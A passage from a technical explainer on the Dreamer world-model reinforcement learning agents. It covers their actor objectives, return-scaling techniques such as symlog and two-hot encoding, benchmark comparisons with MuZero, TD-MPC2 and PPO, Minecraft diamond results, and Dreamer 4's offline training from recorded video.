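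For example, if the block lies one unit ahead of the gripper and the critic values position $x$ at $1-(1-x)^2$, a move of 0.4 has a value of 0.64. The slope at that point is $2(1-0.4) = 1.2$. Because the slope is positive, a longer move would have been better, although the agent never tried one.

The policy picks its actions partly at random, and a random draw cannot be differentiated directly. Dreamer therefore computes each action as $a = \tanh(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)$, where the policy network outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and all the randomness comes from a separate number $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ held fixed, the action changes smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so it can be differentiated with respect to them.

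This method gives a separate slope for every component of an action, whereas an advantage is a single number for the whole action. The separate slopes help with a body like the simulated humanoid in the DreamerV2 paper, which has 21 action dimensions and learned to walk from images alone. But the slopes depend on the model's accuracy, and a network can predict outcomes fairly well and still be wrong about how they change with the action. Hafner and colleagues note that earlier researchers often avoided gradients through learned models to be robust to such errors.

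Atari games raise another difficulty. Joystick actions are discrete, and so are DreamerV2's latent states, so the return has no true slope with respect to either. Straight-through gradients supply an approximation, but with a systematic error. DreamerV2 therefore allows a mixture of the two methods:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\rho\,\ln\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\mathrm{sg}(R^\lambda_t - v_t) \;-\; (1-\rho)\,R^\lambda_t \;-\; \eta\,\mathrm{H}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)]$$

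The term weighted by $\rho$ is the score-function (Reinforce) estimator, the update used in the worked example. The next term sends gradients through the model. The last term rewards entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, so the agent keeps trying different actions.

The score-function estimator is unbiased, so its gradient estimates are correct on average, but the estimate from any one rollout is noisy. Hafner and colleagues tested an early version of DreamerV2 that combined this estimator with gradients through the model, removing each in turn. Without the score-function estimator, scores fell on 44 of 55 Atari games and the median score dropped from 1.64 to 0.69. Without the gradients through the model, the agent did worse on 24 games, better on 18 and about the same on 13.

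The finished agent uses only the score function on Atari ($\rho = 1$) and only gradients through the model for continuous control ($\rho = 0$), where they worked much better. A variant that changed $\rho$ and the entropy weight during training raised the Atari median from 2.15 to 2.64. But both versions scored 0.28 on the measure that Hafner and colleagues consider most reliable, which compares scores with human world records and caps them at the record.

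DreamerV3 uses the score-function estimator for both discrete and continuous actions. The estimator needs only the probability of the chosen action, so the same update works for both, without setting $\rho$ for each domain. The estimator's noise matters less when the world model can supply thousands of rollouts for each update. But the size of the update now depends on the size of the rewards, so DreamerV3 also normalises returns.

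Dreamer 4 keeps only the sign of each advantage. It adapts PMPO, an objective from earlier work on learning from preferences. PMPO sorts the imagined states into a set $D^+$, where the advantage is zero or more, and a set $D^-$, where it is negative:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{i \in D^+}\ln\pi(a_i \mid s_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{i \in D^-}\ln\pi(a_i \mid s_i) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot \mid s_i)]$$

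In the worked example, both actions go into the positive set with equal weight, so the difference between 0.66 and 0.8 has no effect. Dreamer 4 trains one policy on 20 Minecraft tasks, and ignoring magnitudes prevents the tasks with the largest returns from dominating. But it also means that an advantage of 0.001, which may be just critic error, counts as much as an advantage of 100. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the positive and negative sets also count equally, whatever their sizes. If 990 imagined states have positive advantages and 10 have negative ones, each negative state has 99 times the weight of a positive one.

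The last term is the penalty for leaving the cloned policy. Before practising in the model, Dreamer 4 learns to imitate the actions people take in its recordings (behavioural cloning), then keeps a frozen copy of that policy as $\pi_{\text{prior}}$. The penalty is large when the new policy favours actions that the copy almost never takes, and much smaller when it only becomes more selective among actions the copy often takes. If the copy gives an action a probability of 1% and the new policy gives it 50%, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. If the copy splits its choices evenly between two actions and the new policy chooses one of them 99% of the time, the divergence is about 0.64 nats.

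Hafner and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3 to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. The penalty matters more for Dreamer 4 than for its predecessors because Dreamer 4 collects no new data that could expose a strategy that works only in the model. The penalty also makes it harder to discover a good strategy that no player in the recordings used.

| Version | What moves the actor | In its favour | Main cost |
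|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | Slope of the return, through the model | Little noise, and a direction for each part of an action | Depends on the model's slopes |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | Slope, advantage or a mixture | Can suit both discrete and continuous actions | People choose the mixture |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Advantage | One update for every kind of action | Noisier, and sensitive to reward scale |
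| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Sign of the advantage, with a penalty | Ignores reward scale and stays near recorded behaviour | Ignores the size of a gain and discourages novelty |

### The 2019 results

Hafner and colleagues tested the first Dreamer on 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged body run. The agent saw only images. The highest possible score on each task was about 1,000. They compared Dreamer with PlaNet, which chooses actions by search, and with D4PG, which has no world model.

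| Task | PlaNet, 5 million steps | D4PG, 100 million steps | Dreamer, 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | 3 | 92 | 365 |
| Cartpole swing-up, sparse reward | 1 | 482 | 812 |
| Cheetah run | 496 | 524 | 895 |
| Finger spin | 495 | 986 | 499 |
| Reacher, hard | 187 | 957 | 817 |
| Walker walk | 945 | 968 | 962 |
| Average of all reported tasks | 333 | 786 | 823 |

Dreamer's average of 823 includes two tasks with a four-legged robot for which D4PG has no scores, so it isn't directly comparable to D4PG's 786. On the 18 tasks they share, Dreamer averages 814. D4PG scored higher on 12 of those 18, though on five of the 12 by fewer than 20 points. Dreamer leads on average because it won by large margins on the other six. The clearest result is Dreamer's efficiency, since it reached this level with a twentieth of the real experience D4PG used.

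Dreamer beat PlaNet on all 20 tasks, although the comparison somewhat disadvantaged PlaNet. The original PlaNet varied the number of simulator steps per decision by task, while in this comparison both agents used two on every task.

To isolate the critic's contribution, Hafner and colleagues also trained a policy in the same world model without one, so that it maximised only the rewards inside each rollout. With 20-step rollouts, Dreamer outperformed both this version and PlaNet's search on 16 tasks and tied on the other four. The version without a critic could walk, which mostly takes quick reactions, but failed on tasks such as the acrobot, where early swings lead to reward much later. With the critic, Dreamer did well even when rollouts were short.

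### Planning when an action is needed

PlaNet predicts about 120,000 steps to choose each action, then discards them. The 2019 Dreamer imagines 7,500 steps per decision during training and uses them to improve its policy, which can then act without lookahead. However, a search focuses on the current situation, so if the block lies at an angle that was rare in training, planning may find a grasp that the policy would miss.

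PlaNet's poor scores do not show that planning agents in general do badly, because PlaNet has no critic and cannot account for rewards beyond the 12 steps it plans ahead. Other planning agents can account for later rewards. DeepMind's MuZero learns a model that predicts rewards, values and promising actions without reconstructing images. Before each move it builds a tree of possible futures, exploring the more promising branches further, and it then trains its policy to imitate the result of the search. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, works with continuous actions. It searches over short action sequences in a latent model, uses its learned policy to suggest some of them, and adds a learned value at the end of each.

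MuZero's tree search takes a lot of computation. Hafner and colleagues put its original Atari training at 20 billion frames and 80 accelerator-days per game, compared with 200 million frames and 10 accelerator-days for DreamerV2. A version of MuZero that reuses its data more also trained on 200 million frames, but still took 80 accelerator-days. Hafner and colleagues also say that tree search is hard to run in parallel, and that it could be combined with a Dreamer world model.

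DreamerV3 scored higher than MuZero overall on Atari when each agent was trained on 200 million frames, but the results vary widely by game. Hafner and colleagues report that MuZero scored 56,835 on *Alien* to DreamerV3's 10,977, while DreamerV3 scored 26,432 on *Private Eye* to MuZero's 100. The agents also learn different kinds of model, so these scores do not show whether planning or a trained policy makes better use of the same model.

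### Writing the policy from source code

Both approaches assume that the agent must try many actions, in the world or in the model, to learn a good policy. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, question this assumption for environments whose source code is available. They gave the code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6 Astra. Codex read the rules, wrote a program to choose actions, ran it in the environment and revised it. The finished program then played without the language model.

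On eight tasks, the comparison included DreamerV3 with a budget of 10 million steps. Zhang and colleagues counted the real steps that each method needed to reach a set score, including the coding agent's failed attempts:

| Task | Written programs | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key and open a door) | 1,789 | 400,000 |
| FourRooms (navigation) | 3,651 | 3,100,000 |
| Memory (recall an earlier object) | 1,221 | Not reached |
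| LunarLander, no wind | 20,316 | 1,100,000 |
| BipedalWalker | 529,773 | 2,166,667 |

The programs needed much less real experience than DreamerV3 on every task, but DreamerV3 finished with higher scores on the two walking tasks. The programs also struggled with precise movement in separate tests on recorded data. They beat established methods at mazes and kitchen tasks, but trailed the best of them at simulated running and controlling a robotic hand.

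Reading the source code accounts for only part of the advantage. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the code and gave Codex only the task description and feedback from its attempts, Codex still solved all four grid-world tasks every time. Across 16 tasks, access to the code improved the average score on eight, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. These are well-known public benchmarks, so the language model may have learned a good deal about them during training. The step counts don't include that training.

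The code helped most when there was little experience to learn from. On a kitchen task with few successful recordings, the programs scored 96 with the code and 41 without it. The agent could tell from the recorded rewards that some object had reached its target, and the code let it work out which one.

Codex improves the policy in this loop by rewriting its rules, but the language model and its way of revising programs stay the same. The method also needs a model of the environment that someone has already written. Nobody has source code for the table in front of the robot arm, and Dreamer's learned model consists of millions of network weights that are not readable as rules. WorldCoder, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues discuss, combines the two ideas. Its language model uses the agent's experience to write a program that predicts the environment, and the agent then plans with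 that program.

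## Making one set of settings work across many tasks

Moving a reinforcement learning agent from Atari games to a robot arm usually means retuning it. Settings (hyperparameters) such as the learning rate, batch size and amount of random exploration can decide whether the agent learns at all, and values that suit one kind of task often fail on another. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare two standard agents that have no world model: Rainbow, common on Atari, and TD3, common on simulated robots. TD3's usual learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's. TD3 also updates its target network (the older network copy that supplies its training targets) 40 times as often, and it begins with 1,000 random steps where Rainbow takes 20,000. Finding such values takes many training runs, which is impractical when a single run lasts for days.

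Much of the difficulty comes from differences in the size of rewards. The highest scores in Atari games range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*). A common remedy is to clip every reward to a maximum of 1, but this changes the task because the agent can no longer tell a reward of 10 points from a reward of 500. DreamerV3 leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the quantities that its networks learn from.

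### Compressing large numbers

The first technique, symlog, is a logarithm that also works for zero and negative numbers:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \mathrm{symexp}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,(e^{|x|}-1)$$

The network learns to predict the symlog of its target, and symexp turns the prediction back into ordinary units. Small values hardly change, while large ones shrink a great deal:

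| Original value | −100 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symlog | −4.62 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 4.62 | 9.21 | 13.82 |

Suppose a network's output is 0. Under an ordinary squared loss, a target of 10,000 pushes the output 10,000 times as hard as a target of 1. After symlog, it pushes only about 13 times as hard, so one learning rate can work for both. But symlog also makes predictions of large values less precise. An error of 0.1 in the compressed prediction becomes an error of about 0.2 when the true value is 1, and about 1,050 when it is 10,000.

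Hafner and colleagues describe problems with the usual alternatives to symlog. Training on large targets with a plain squared loss can diverge, and losses that limit the effect of large errors make learning stall. Dividing targets by a running average of past values makes them shift during training. DreamerV3 applies symlog to numerical observations, such as joint positions or inventory contents, both when they enter the encoder and when the decoder reconstructs them.

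### Encoding rewards and values in two bins

Squared error on symlog values is not enough for rewards and returns because they are often uncertain. If a state leads to a return of 0 half the time and 1,000 the other half, the critic should predict the average, 500. A network that minimises squared error on symlog values would instead predict the midpoint of 0 and 6.91, the symlog values of the two returns, and symexp converts that midpoint to about 31.

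DreamerV3 therefore predicts rewards and values by classification. The network assigns probabilities to 255 bins, whose positions run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about −485 million to 485 million. The bins are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. To encode a target, the agent divides a weight of 1 between the two nearest bins, a scheme called two-hot encoding. For example, a return of 11 falls between bins at about 9.61 and 11.42. The lower bin gets 23% of the weight and the upper one 77%, so the weighted average of their positions is 11. When returns of 0 and 1,000 are equally likely, the network can assign half its probability to bins near each value and predict the average, 500.

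The loss compares only probabilities, so a target of 11 million doesn't produce a larger error signal than a target of 11. But the bins cover such a wide range that if an untrained critic put just 0.1% too much probability on the highest one, its estimate would be off by about 485,000. Hafner and colleagues therefore start the output weights at zero, which spreads the probability evenly over positive and negative bins and makes every initial prediction zero.

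### Scaling returns for the policy

The policy's update weighs the advantage of each action against the entropy bonus for varied choices. If a game pays out thousands of points, the advantages swamp a bonus that would work well in a game that pays out single points. DreamerV3 fixes the weight of the bonus at 0.0003 and divides the advantages by a measure of how widely returns vary:

$$\frac{R^\lambda_t - v_t}{\max(1, S)}, \qquad S = \mathrm{EMA}\big(\mathrm{Per}(R^\lambda, 95) - \mathrm{Per}(R^\lambda, 5),\ 0.99\big)$$

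Here $\mathrm{Per}(R^\lambda, 95)$ is the 95th percentile of the returns in a batch of imagined rollouts, and EMA is a moving average that keeps 99% of its old value at each update. If the range is 2,000 points, an action whose return is 400 points above the critic's estimate gets a weight of 0.2. If the game's rewards were a hundredth as large, the range would be 20 and the advantage 4, so the weight would still be 0.2.

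Using percentiles limits the influence of rare events. If one rollout in a hundred had a return of a million while the rest had returns between 0 and 100, dividing by the full range would make the differences among the ordinary returns negligible, but the percentile range would stay near 100.

The lower limit of 1 matters when rewards are sparse. Before the robot arm first lifts the block, nearly all its imagined returns are close to 0, and the differences between them come mostly from the critic's errors. With a range of 0.01 and no limit, an error of 0.002 would get a weight of 0.2, as much as the 400-point gain in the game. The limit keeps that weight at 0.002, so the entropy bonus has more influence and the arm keeps exploring. The size of small rewards still matters, because giving the arm 0.001 for a grasp instead of 1 would make the bonus far stronger in comparison.

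DreamerV3 also rebalances the divergence losses of its world model and limits the size of each update. The limit is 30% of the size of the weights being changed, so it does not depend on the scale of the loss.

### From 55 Atari games to more than 150 tasks

In 2020, Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV2 separately on each of 55 Atari games for 200 million frames, using one graphics processor (GPU) per game. Its median score was more than twice a professional games tester's, and it beat the best earlier agents that trained on a single GPU. It was the first agent to reach human level on the Atari benchmark by learning its behaviour inside a separately trained world model. People had to change several of its settings for continuous control, though, including the rule for updating the actor.

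For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues kept the same losses, learning rate, batch size and rollout length for more than 150 tasks in eight domains. They compared it with agents that specialists had designed or tuned for each domain, and with PPO, a widely used agent without a world model, which also kept one set of settings throughout. Hafner and colleagues gave these scores in the 2023 paper:

| Domain | Tasks | Measure | DreamerV3 | A strong specialist | PPO |
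|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | Median, human tester = 100 | 830 | 693 (MuZero) | 180 |
| Atari100k, 400,000 frames | 26 | Mean, human tester = 100 | 125 | 105 (IRIS) | 11 |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | Normalised mean | 66.0 | 64.9 (PPG) | 42.8 |
| DMLab, three-dimensional mazes and puzzles | 30 | Mean, capped at human level = 100 | 71.4 | 66.3 (IMPALA, ten times the data) | 35.9 |
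| Control from joint positions and speeds | 18 | Mean, maximum about 1,000 | 754 | 733 (D4PG) | 215 |
| Control from images | 20 | Mean, maximum about 1,000 | 786 | 705 (DrQ-v2) | 206 |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tests | 23 | Mean, maximum 100 | 66 | 60 (Boot DQN) | 49 |
| Minecraft | 1 | Return, maximum about 12 | 9.1 | 7.1 (IMPALA) | 5.1 |

(The paper's tables for the two control domains swap the labels for mean and median, and the figures here are the means.)

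DreamerV3's margins over PPO are large everywhere, but several of its margins over the specialists are small. On Atari100k, its median of 49 was slightly below the 51 of TWM, another agent with a world model. The table omits EfficientZero, which reached a mean of 190 on Atari100k using a changed version of the environment.

BSuite scores skills separately, which shows differences that a single average would hide. DreamerV3 had the best score for coping with different reward scales, 0.82 against 0.73 for the next best agent, as its rescaling should produce. For exploration it scored 0.01, while Boot DQN, an agent built for exploration, scored 0.68. Most of that gap comes from *Deep Sea*, a test that DreamerV3 never solved, where the main reward lies at the end of one long sequence of correct moves.

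The replay ratio was not one of the fixed settings and ranged from 32 to 1,024 across these benchmarks. In the 2023 paper, the model also had 12 million parameters for the control tasks and 200 million elsewhere. Using the smaller model saved time and did not affect the scores. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) notes that DreamerV3 trains a new model for every environment. Nothing it learns in one Atari game therefore helps it in the next.

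### Diamonds in Minecraft

Dreamer's best-known result is collecting diamonds in Minecraft, a task that Hafner called an afterthought, according to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*. Because the team had not planned for the task, it was a good check on whether the settings would work on something unfamiliar. A player starts in a randomly generated world and has to gather wood, craft a series of tools and dig deep underground to find diamonds. Earlier agents had relied on recordings of human players or on lessons that grew harder as the agents learned.

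Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents to play Minecraft with the default settings. Each trained for nine days on one GPU, playing 64 copies of the game in parallel. All ten found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. The team also tuned PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA, but none of the agents using those algorithms found a diamond. Some got as far as the iron pickaxe, the last tool needed.

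However, finding one diamond during training is a weak test. At the end of the 100 million steps, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes. An episode lasts up to 30 minutes, and experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

The task was also simpler than the game people play, in several ways:

- Blocks broke within a few steps. In the normal game, a player has to hold down the mouse button for up to 400 steps to break a block of wood. An untrained policy choosing at random among 25 actions would do so with a probability of $25^{-400}$, or about $10^{-559}$.
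- Crafting an item took a single action, with no need to move the mouse around a menu.
- The agent saw an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, but it also received exact figures for its inventory, health, hunger and breath.
- The agent earned a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, once per episode, beginning with the first log.

These simplifications make it harder to compare Dreamer with VPT, an earlier agent that learned from recordings of human play and then by reinforcement learning, using 720 GPUs for nine days. VPT crafted items with the mouse and broke blocks at normal speed. Comparing Dreamer with PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA is more informative because they played the same simplified game.

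Milestone rewards may explain how an agent that failed at *Deep Sea* could find diamonds in Minecraft. People chose the steps towards the diamond that earn a reward, so the agent never has to discover the whole sequence by chance. Hafner and colleagues later trained Dreamer 4 to obtain diamonds using only recorded data.

### Removing techniques and enlarging the model

Hafner and colleagues removed the rescaling and balancing techniques one at a time on 14 varied tasks. Every technique helped on average. The balanced divergence losses mattered most, followed by the scaling of returns and then the two-hot encoding. But each technique was critical on some tasks and made no difference on others. An engineer with only one task could probably drop several of them. DreamerV3 needs them all because its settings are fixed before anyone knows which problem a new task will pose.

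The same settings also worked for larger networks. On Crafter and one DMLab task, Hafner and colleagues trained six sizes of agent, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, without changing the learning rate or the batch size. The larger agents reached higher scores with less interaction with the environment. This would be useful for a robot arm, where adding computation is usually easier than collecting another thousand grasps, though two simulated tasks are limited evidence that a robot would benefit.

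### Carrying the techniques to other algorithms

If symlog, two-hot encoding and return scaling solve a general problem, they should help other agents too. Sullivan and colleagues tested this by adding them to PPO, together with two smaller techniques from DreamerV3. The experiments covered 57 Atari games and 35 control tasks, and took more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

| Setting | Effect of adding all the techniques to PPO |
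|---|---|
| Atari with rewards clipped to 1 | About the same score |
| Atari with full rewards | Much better, and almost as good as PPO with clipping |
| Control tasks, with returns between 0 and 1,000 | Worse |

Symlog accounted for most of PPO's gain on Atari with full rewards. Two-hot encoding lowered PPO's scores in nearly every test, and on the control tasks PPO did better when Sullivan and colleagues removed it. They also had to slow the moving average used in return scaling, by different amounts for the two groups of tasks. DreamerV3 is supposed to avoid this kind of adjustment.

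So the techniques mainly replace reward clipping, and they bring little benefit where returns are already on a reasonable scale. PPO already normalises advantages, which leaves less for the techniques to fix. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the techniques may help DreamerV3 because its actor and critic are weaker than PPO, or because the techniques matter most for the world model. They did not run DreamerV3, so their experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

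The techniques have carried over better to agents with a similar design. The planning agent TD-MPC2 uses DreamerV3's percentile scaling. For R2-Dreamer, Morihira and colleagues kept almost all of DreamerV3's settings but replaced its image reconstruction. One configuration worked on all their benchmarks.

### Later comparisons

Fujimoto and colleagues built MR.Q to test whether a general agent needs imagined practice. Like a world model, MR.Q learns to predict rewards, the end of an episode and its own next internal state over a few steps, but it uses these predictions only to learn a good internal description of the situation. The critic and the policy train on stored real experience, without imagined rollouts. With one set of settings on 118 environments, MR.Q was competitive with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, used smaller networks and ran much faster.

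Fujimoto and colleagues propose that the main benefit of learning a model is the internal description it produces, and that the rollouts add little. They prove this for a simple case in which the value is a weighted sum of fixed features. Learning the weights from experience then gives the same answer as fitting a linear model of the environment and adding up the rewards it predicts. Neural networks are not linear, so the proof does not cover DreamerV3 or MR.Q. But the proposal fits the finding that DreamerV3 depends mainly on its reconstruction signal. If it is right, practice in a learned model may not be what makes the agent good. A direct test would train one agent's policy twice using the same learned states, once with imagined rollouts and once without.

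Teams report different results on simulated control tasks. Hafner and colleagues report in *Nature* that DreamerV3 matches TD-MPC2 when the agent receives joint positions and beats it when the agent receives images. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that both an older and a newer version of the DreamerV3 code scored below TD-MPC2. The two versions also scored differently from each other, probably because the newer one no longer sends gradients through the model to update its actor. Differences in tasks and training budgets could explain some of the disagreement between the teams.

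Several agents from 2026 do better than DreamerV3 on particular tests. EADream, a world-model agent introduced in *From Observations to Events* (2026), consistently beat it in a set of Atari comparisons, even when the researchers varied the settings that EADream adds. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) develops a planning agent and compares it with baselines including BRC, SimBa-v2 and DR.Q, three recent agents that do no imagined practice. DR.Q follows MR.Q in using a model only to shape the internal description.

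Other tests change the surroundings after training. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and then altered, for example, the background, lighting or camera position. DreamerV3 averaged 635 on six control tasks and 64 on four robot-arm tasks, compared with 599 and 40 for TD-MPC2. VIGOR, a version of TD-MPC2 that learns to make the same predictions from an image and an altered copy of it, scored 778 and 132. Adding the method to DreamerV3 also improved its results. An agent whose settings work across many tasks can therefore still fail when the surroundings change within one task, such as when someone changes the tablecloth under the blocks a robot arm has learned to lift.

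### What people still choose

When the *Nature* paper appeared, Hafner told Scientific American that Dreamer allows AI "to self-improve over time" without a person spelling out what to do. In Minecraft, DreamerV3's world model and policy improved without anyone adjusting a setting for the game or showing the agent how to play, work that people had done for nearly every earlier agent. People still supplied the 12 milestones and the simplified controls.

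The learning procedure adapts only narrowly. The range $S$ follows the returns, so the size of the policy's updates adjusts to each task. But the percentiles, the limit of 1 and the decision to divide by a range stay fixed throughout training, whereas an agent with learned update rules could change them. Hafner and colleagues chose them after trying alternatives, including normalised advantages and a fixed entropy target, and rejecting those that needed different settings in different domains. *From Observations to Events* describes DreamerV3's world model as the product of tuning across many settings. That tuning took place before the reported runs, so their step counts do not include the steps it used.

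Dreamer's developers have also continued to adjust its settings between training runs since publication. *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide to the version of the algorithm in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses the published paper as its reference because the Dreamer team's code keeps changing, and the code's settings for particular experiments can now differ from those in the paper.

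## Training an agent from recorded video alone

DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising in the game. Training a real robot arm through practice would be slow and risky. Hafner and colleagues built Dreamer 4 to learn offline instead, from recorded data. In September 2025 they reported that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the game.

The recordings come from VPT, the OpenAI project behind an earlier Minecraft agent. OpenAI hired contractors to play the game and recorded their screens at 20 frames per second, every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events such as crafting a tool. The Dreamer 4 team used 2,541 hours of this play and held back a tenth for testing.

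### Three phases of training

Dreamer 4 goes through three phases, each of them once.

1. Learn the world model. A network called the tokenizer compresses each frame from about 690,000 pixel values to 8,192 numbers. During training it sees each picture with a random share of it hidden, up to 90%, and learns to reconstruct the whole. A second network, the dynamics model, then learns to predict the compressed form of the next frame from earlier frames and actions.
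2. Add a policy and a reward predictor. These are small networks, called heads, attached to the dynamics model. The policy head learns to imitate what the players did on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. The reward head learns to predict when a task succeeds, using the event log as its source of rewards.
3. Practise in imagination. From a recorded moment, the dynamics model predicts the frames, the policy head chooses the actions and the reward head scores the result. A value head estimates the return beyond the end of the rollout. Only the policy and value heads change in this phase.

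Dreamer 4's tokenizer has 400 million parameters and its dynamics model has 1.6 billion, making it ten times the size of the DreamerV3 agent that played Minecraft. DreamerV3 trained on one GPU, while Dreamer 4 used 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips.

Telling the network its task could bias the world model. Recordings labelled "mine a diamond" tend to end with a diamond, so a dynamics model that had access to the label might predict a diamond whatever the player did, which would make practice in it worthless. To guard against this, Hafner and colleagues hide the task from the part of the transformer that predicts frames, though the part that reads the task can still use the frames and actions. They also train the frame predictions only on sequences drawn evenly from all the recordings, while the policy head imitates only sequences in which a player completed a task.

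In the last phase the team freezes the transformer, partly to save computation, although training all of it brought small additional gains. The policy head learns with the PMPO objective described earlier. Earlier Dreamers started a rollout from every step of a recorded sequence. Here the team starts only one from each recorded context, which uses less memory and gives more varied starting points.

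### Turning noise into the next frame

Earlier Dreamers draw the next latent state in one go from a set of independent categorical variables. Dreamer 4 has to produce 8,192 numbers that fit together as a picture, and it does so with flow matching, a form of diffusion. Training mixes a real frame $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

The signal level $\tau$ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the clean frame. In the standard version, the network receives a mixture of noise $x_0$ and the clean frame $x_1$ and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the frame. To generate a frame, it starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds $d$ times the predicted velocity, where $d$ is the step size.

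A toy version of the robot arm shows why the number of steps matters. Let the whole next frame be one number, +1 if the gripper holds the block and −1 if the block slips, with equal chances. Suppose the noise, drawn from a standard bell curve, happens to be 0.5. At that point the mixture contains no information about the outcome, so the network's best guess at the frame is the average, 0, and the velocity is −0.5. One full step would therefore end at 0, a blur of both outcomes. Four steps of 0.25 give a different result:

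| Signal level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The first steps move towards the average. As the signal level rises, a position above zero becomes stronger evidence for +1, so the later steps move towards +1, which represents a block that the gripper holds. Starting from −0.5 would lead to −1 instead.

Real frames need many more steps. The team's starting design used 64, each a pass through the whole network, and generated 0.8 frames per second on one Nvidia H100 processor. Shortcut models cut this number by giving the network the step size as an extra input. For the smallest steps, the network learns by ordinary flow matching. For a larger step, it learns to land where two steps of half the size would have taken it:

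$$v_{\text{target}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sg}(b' + b'')$$

Here $b'$ and $b''$ are the network's own velocities for the two half-size steps. In the toy example, training would teach the network that a full step from 0.5 should end near 1, so its velocity for that step would change from −0.5 to about +0.5. Dreamer 4 generates each frame in four steps.

The last ingredient, diffusion forcing, adapts this to video in which each action arrives after the previous frame. A video generator that removes noise from a whole clip at once would need all the actions in advance. Diffusion forcing gives every frame in a training sequence its own random signal level, so the network learns to restore a very noisy frame from a cleaner history. During a rollout, each new frame starts as noise, and Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the frames it has already generated, which makes the model less sensitive to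 small flaws in them. Hafner and colleagues call the combination of shortcut models and diffusion forcing "shortcut forcing".

### Why the model predicts clean frames

In a long rollout, each generated frame becomes part of the history for the next, so small errors can build up until the picture is no longer coherent. Predicting the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ makes this worse because the velocity contains the random noise $x_0$, so the network has to output a lot of fine, grainy detail. Dreamer 4's dynamics model predicts the clean frame $x_1$ instead. According to the team, clean frames are more structured targets, which leaves less room for grainy errors that accumulate.

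The team tested this and other choices by adding them one after another to a plain design. Each version trained for 48 hours and then generated 1,024 videos of about 20 seconds each. They measured quality by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which is lower when the statistics of the generated clips are closer to those of real ones.

| Change, on top of those above it | Frames per second | FVD |
|---|---|---|
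| Plain diffusion forcing, 64 steps per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
| Shortcut model | 9.1 | 329 |
| Network outputs the clean frame | 9.1 | 326 |
| Loss measures errors in the clean frame | 9.1 | 151 |
| Noisier frames count for less in the loss | 9.1 | 102 |
| Training alternates short and long sequences | 9.1 | 80 |
| One layer in four looks back in time | 18.9 | 70 |
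| Attention heads share stored history | 23.2 | 71 |
| Layers that look back no longer mix positions in the frame | 30.1 | 91 |
| Extra scratch tokens | 28.9 | 91 |
| 128 tokens per frame instead of 64 | 25.7 | 66 |
| 256 tokens per frame | 21.4 | 57 |

Having the network output the clean frame made almost no difference until the loss also measured errors in the clean frame, which brought a large gain. This may be because a squared loss on velocities gives the most weight to frames that are nearly finished. An error in the predicted frame becomes $1/(1-\tau)$ times as large in the velocity, so the loss multiplies the squared frame error by $1/(1-\tau)^2$, which is 4 at a signal level $\tau$ of 0.5 and 100 at 0.9. With the complete architecture, using velocities for both the output and the loss worsened FVD from 57 to 124.

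Other changes traded some quality for speed. In one, the layers that attend across time were limited to matching positions in earlier frames. This worsened FVD from 71 to 91, but it saved enough computation to quadruple the tokens per frame, which more than made up for the lost quality. The final model runs at 21.4 frames per second, slightly faster than the game's 20.

FVD can miss failures that matter for an agent. The team computed it on clips of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. A model could score well if each clip looked like Minecraft, even if its video didn't respond to the player's actions or preserve what was behind a wall.

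### Diamonds without practice in the game

In the main test, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. It saw only the screen and used the mouse and keyboard as a person would, even dragging items around the crafting menu, without the simplified controls and inventory figures that DreamerV3 had. An experienced player needs 20 minutes to get a diamond, which is 24,000 actions at 20 actions per second.

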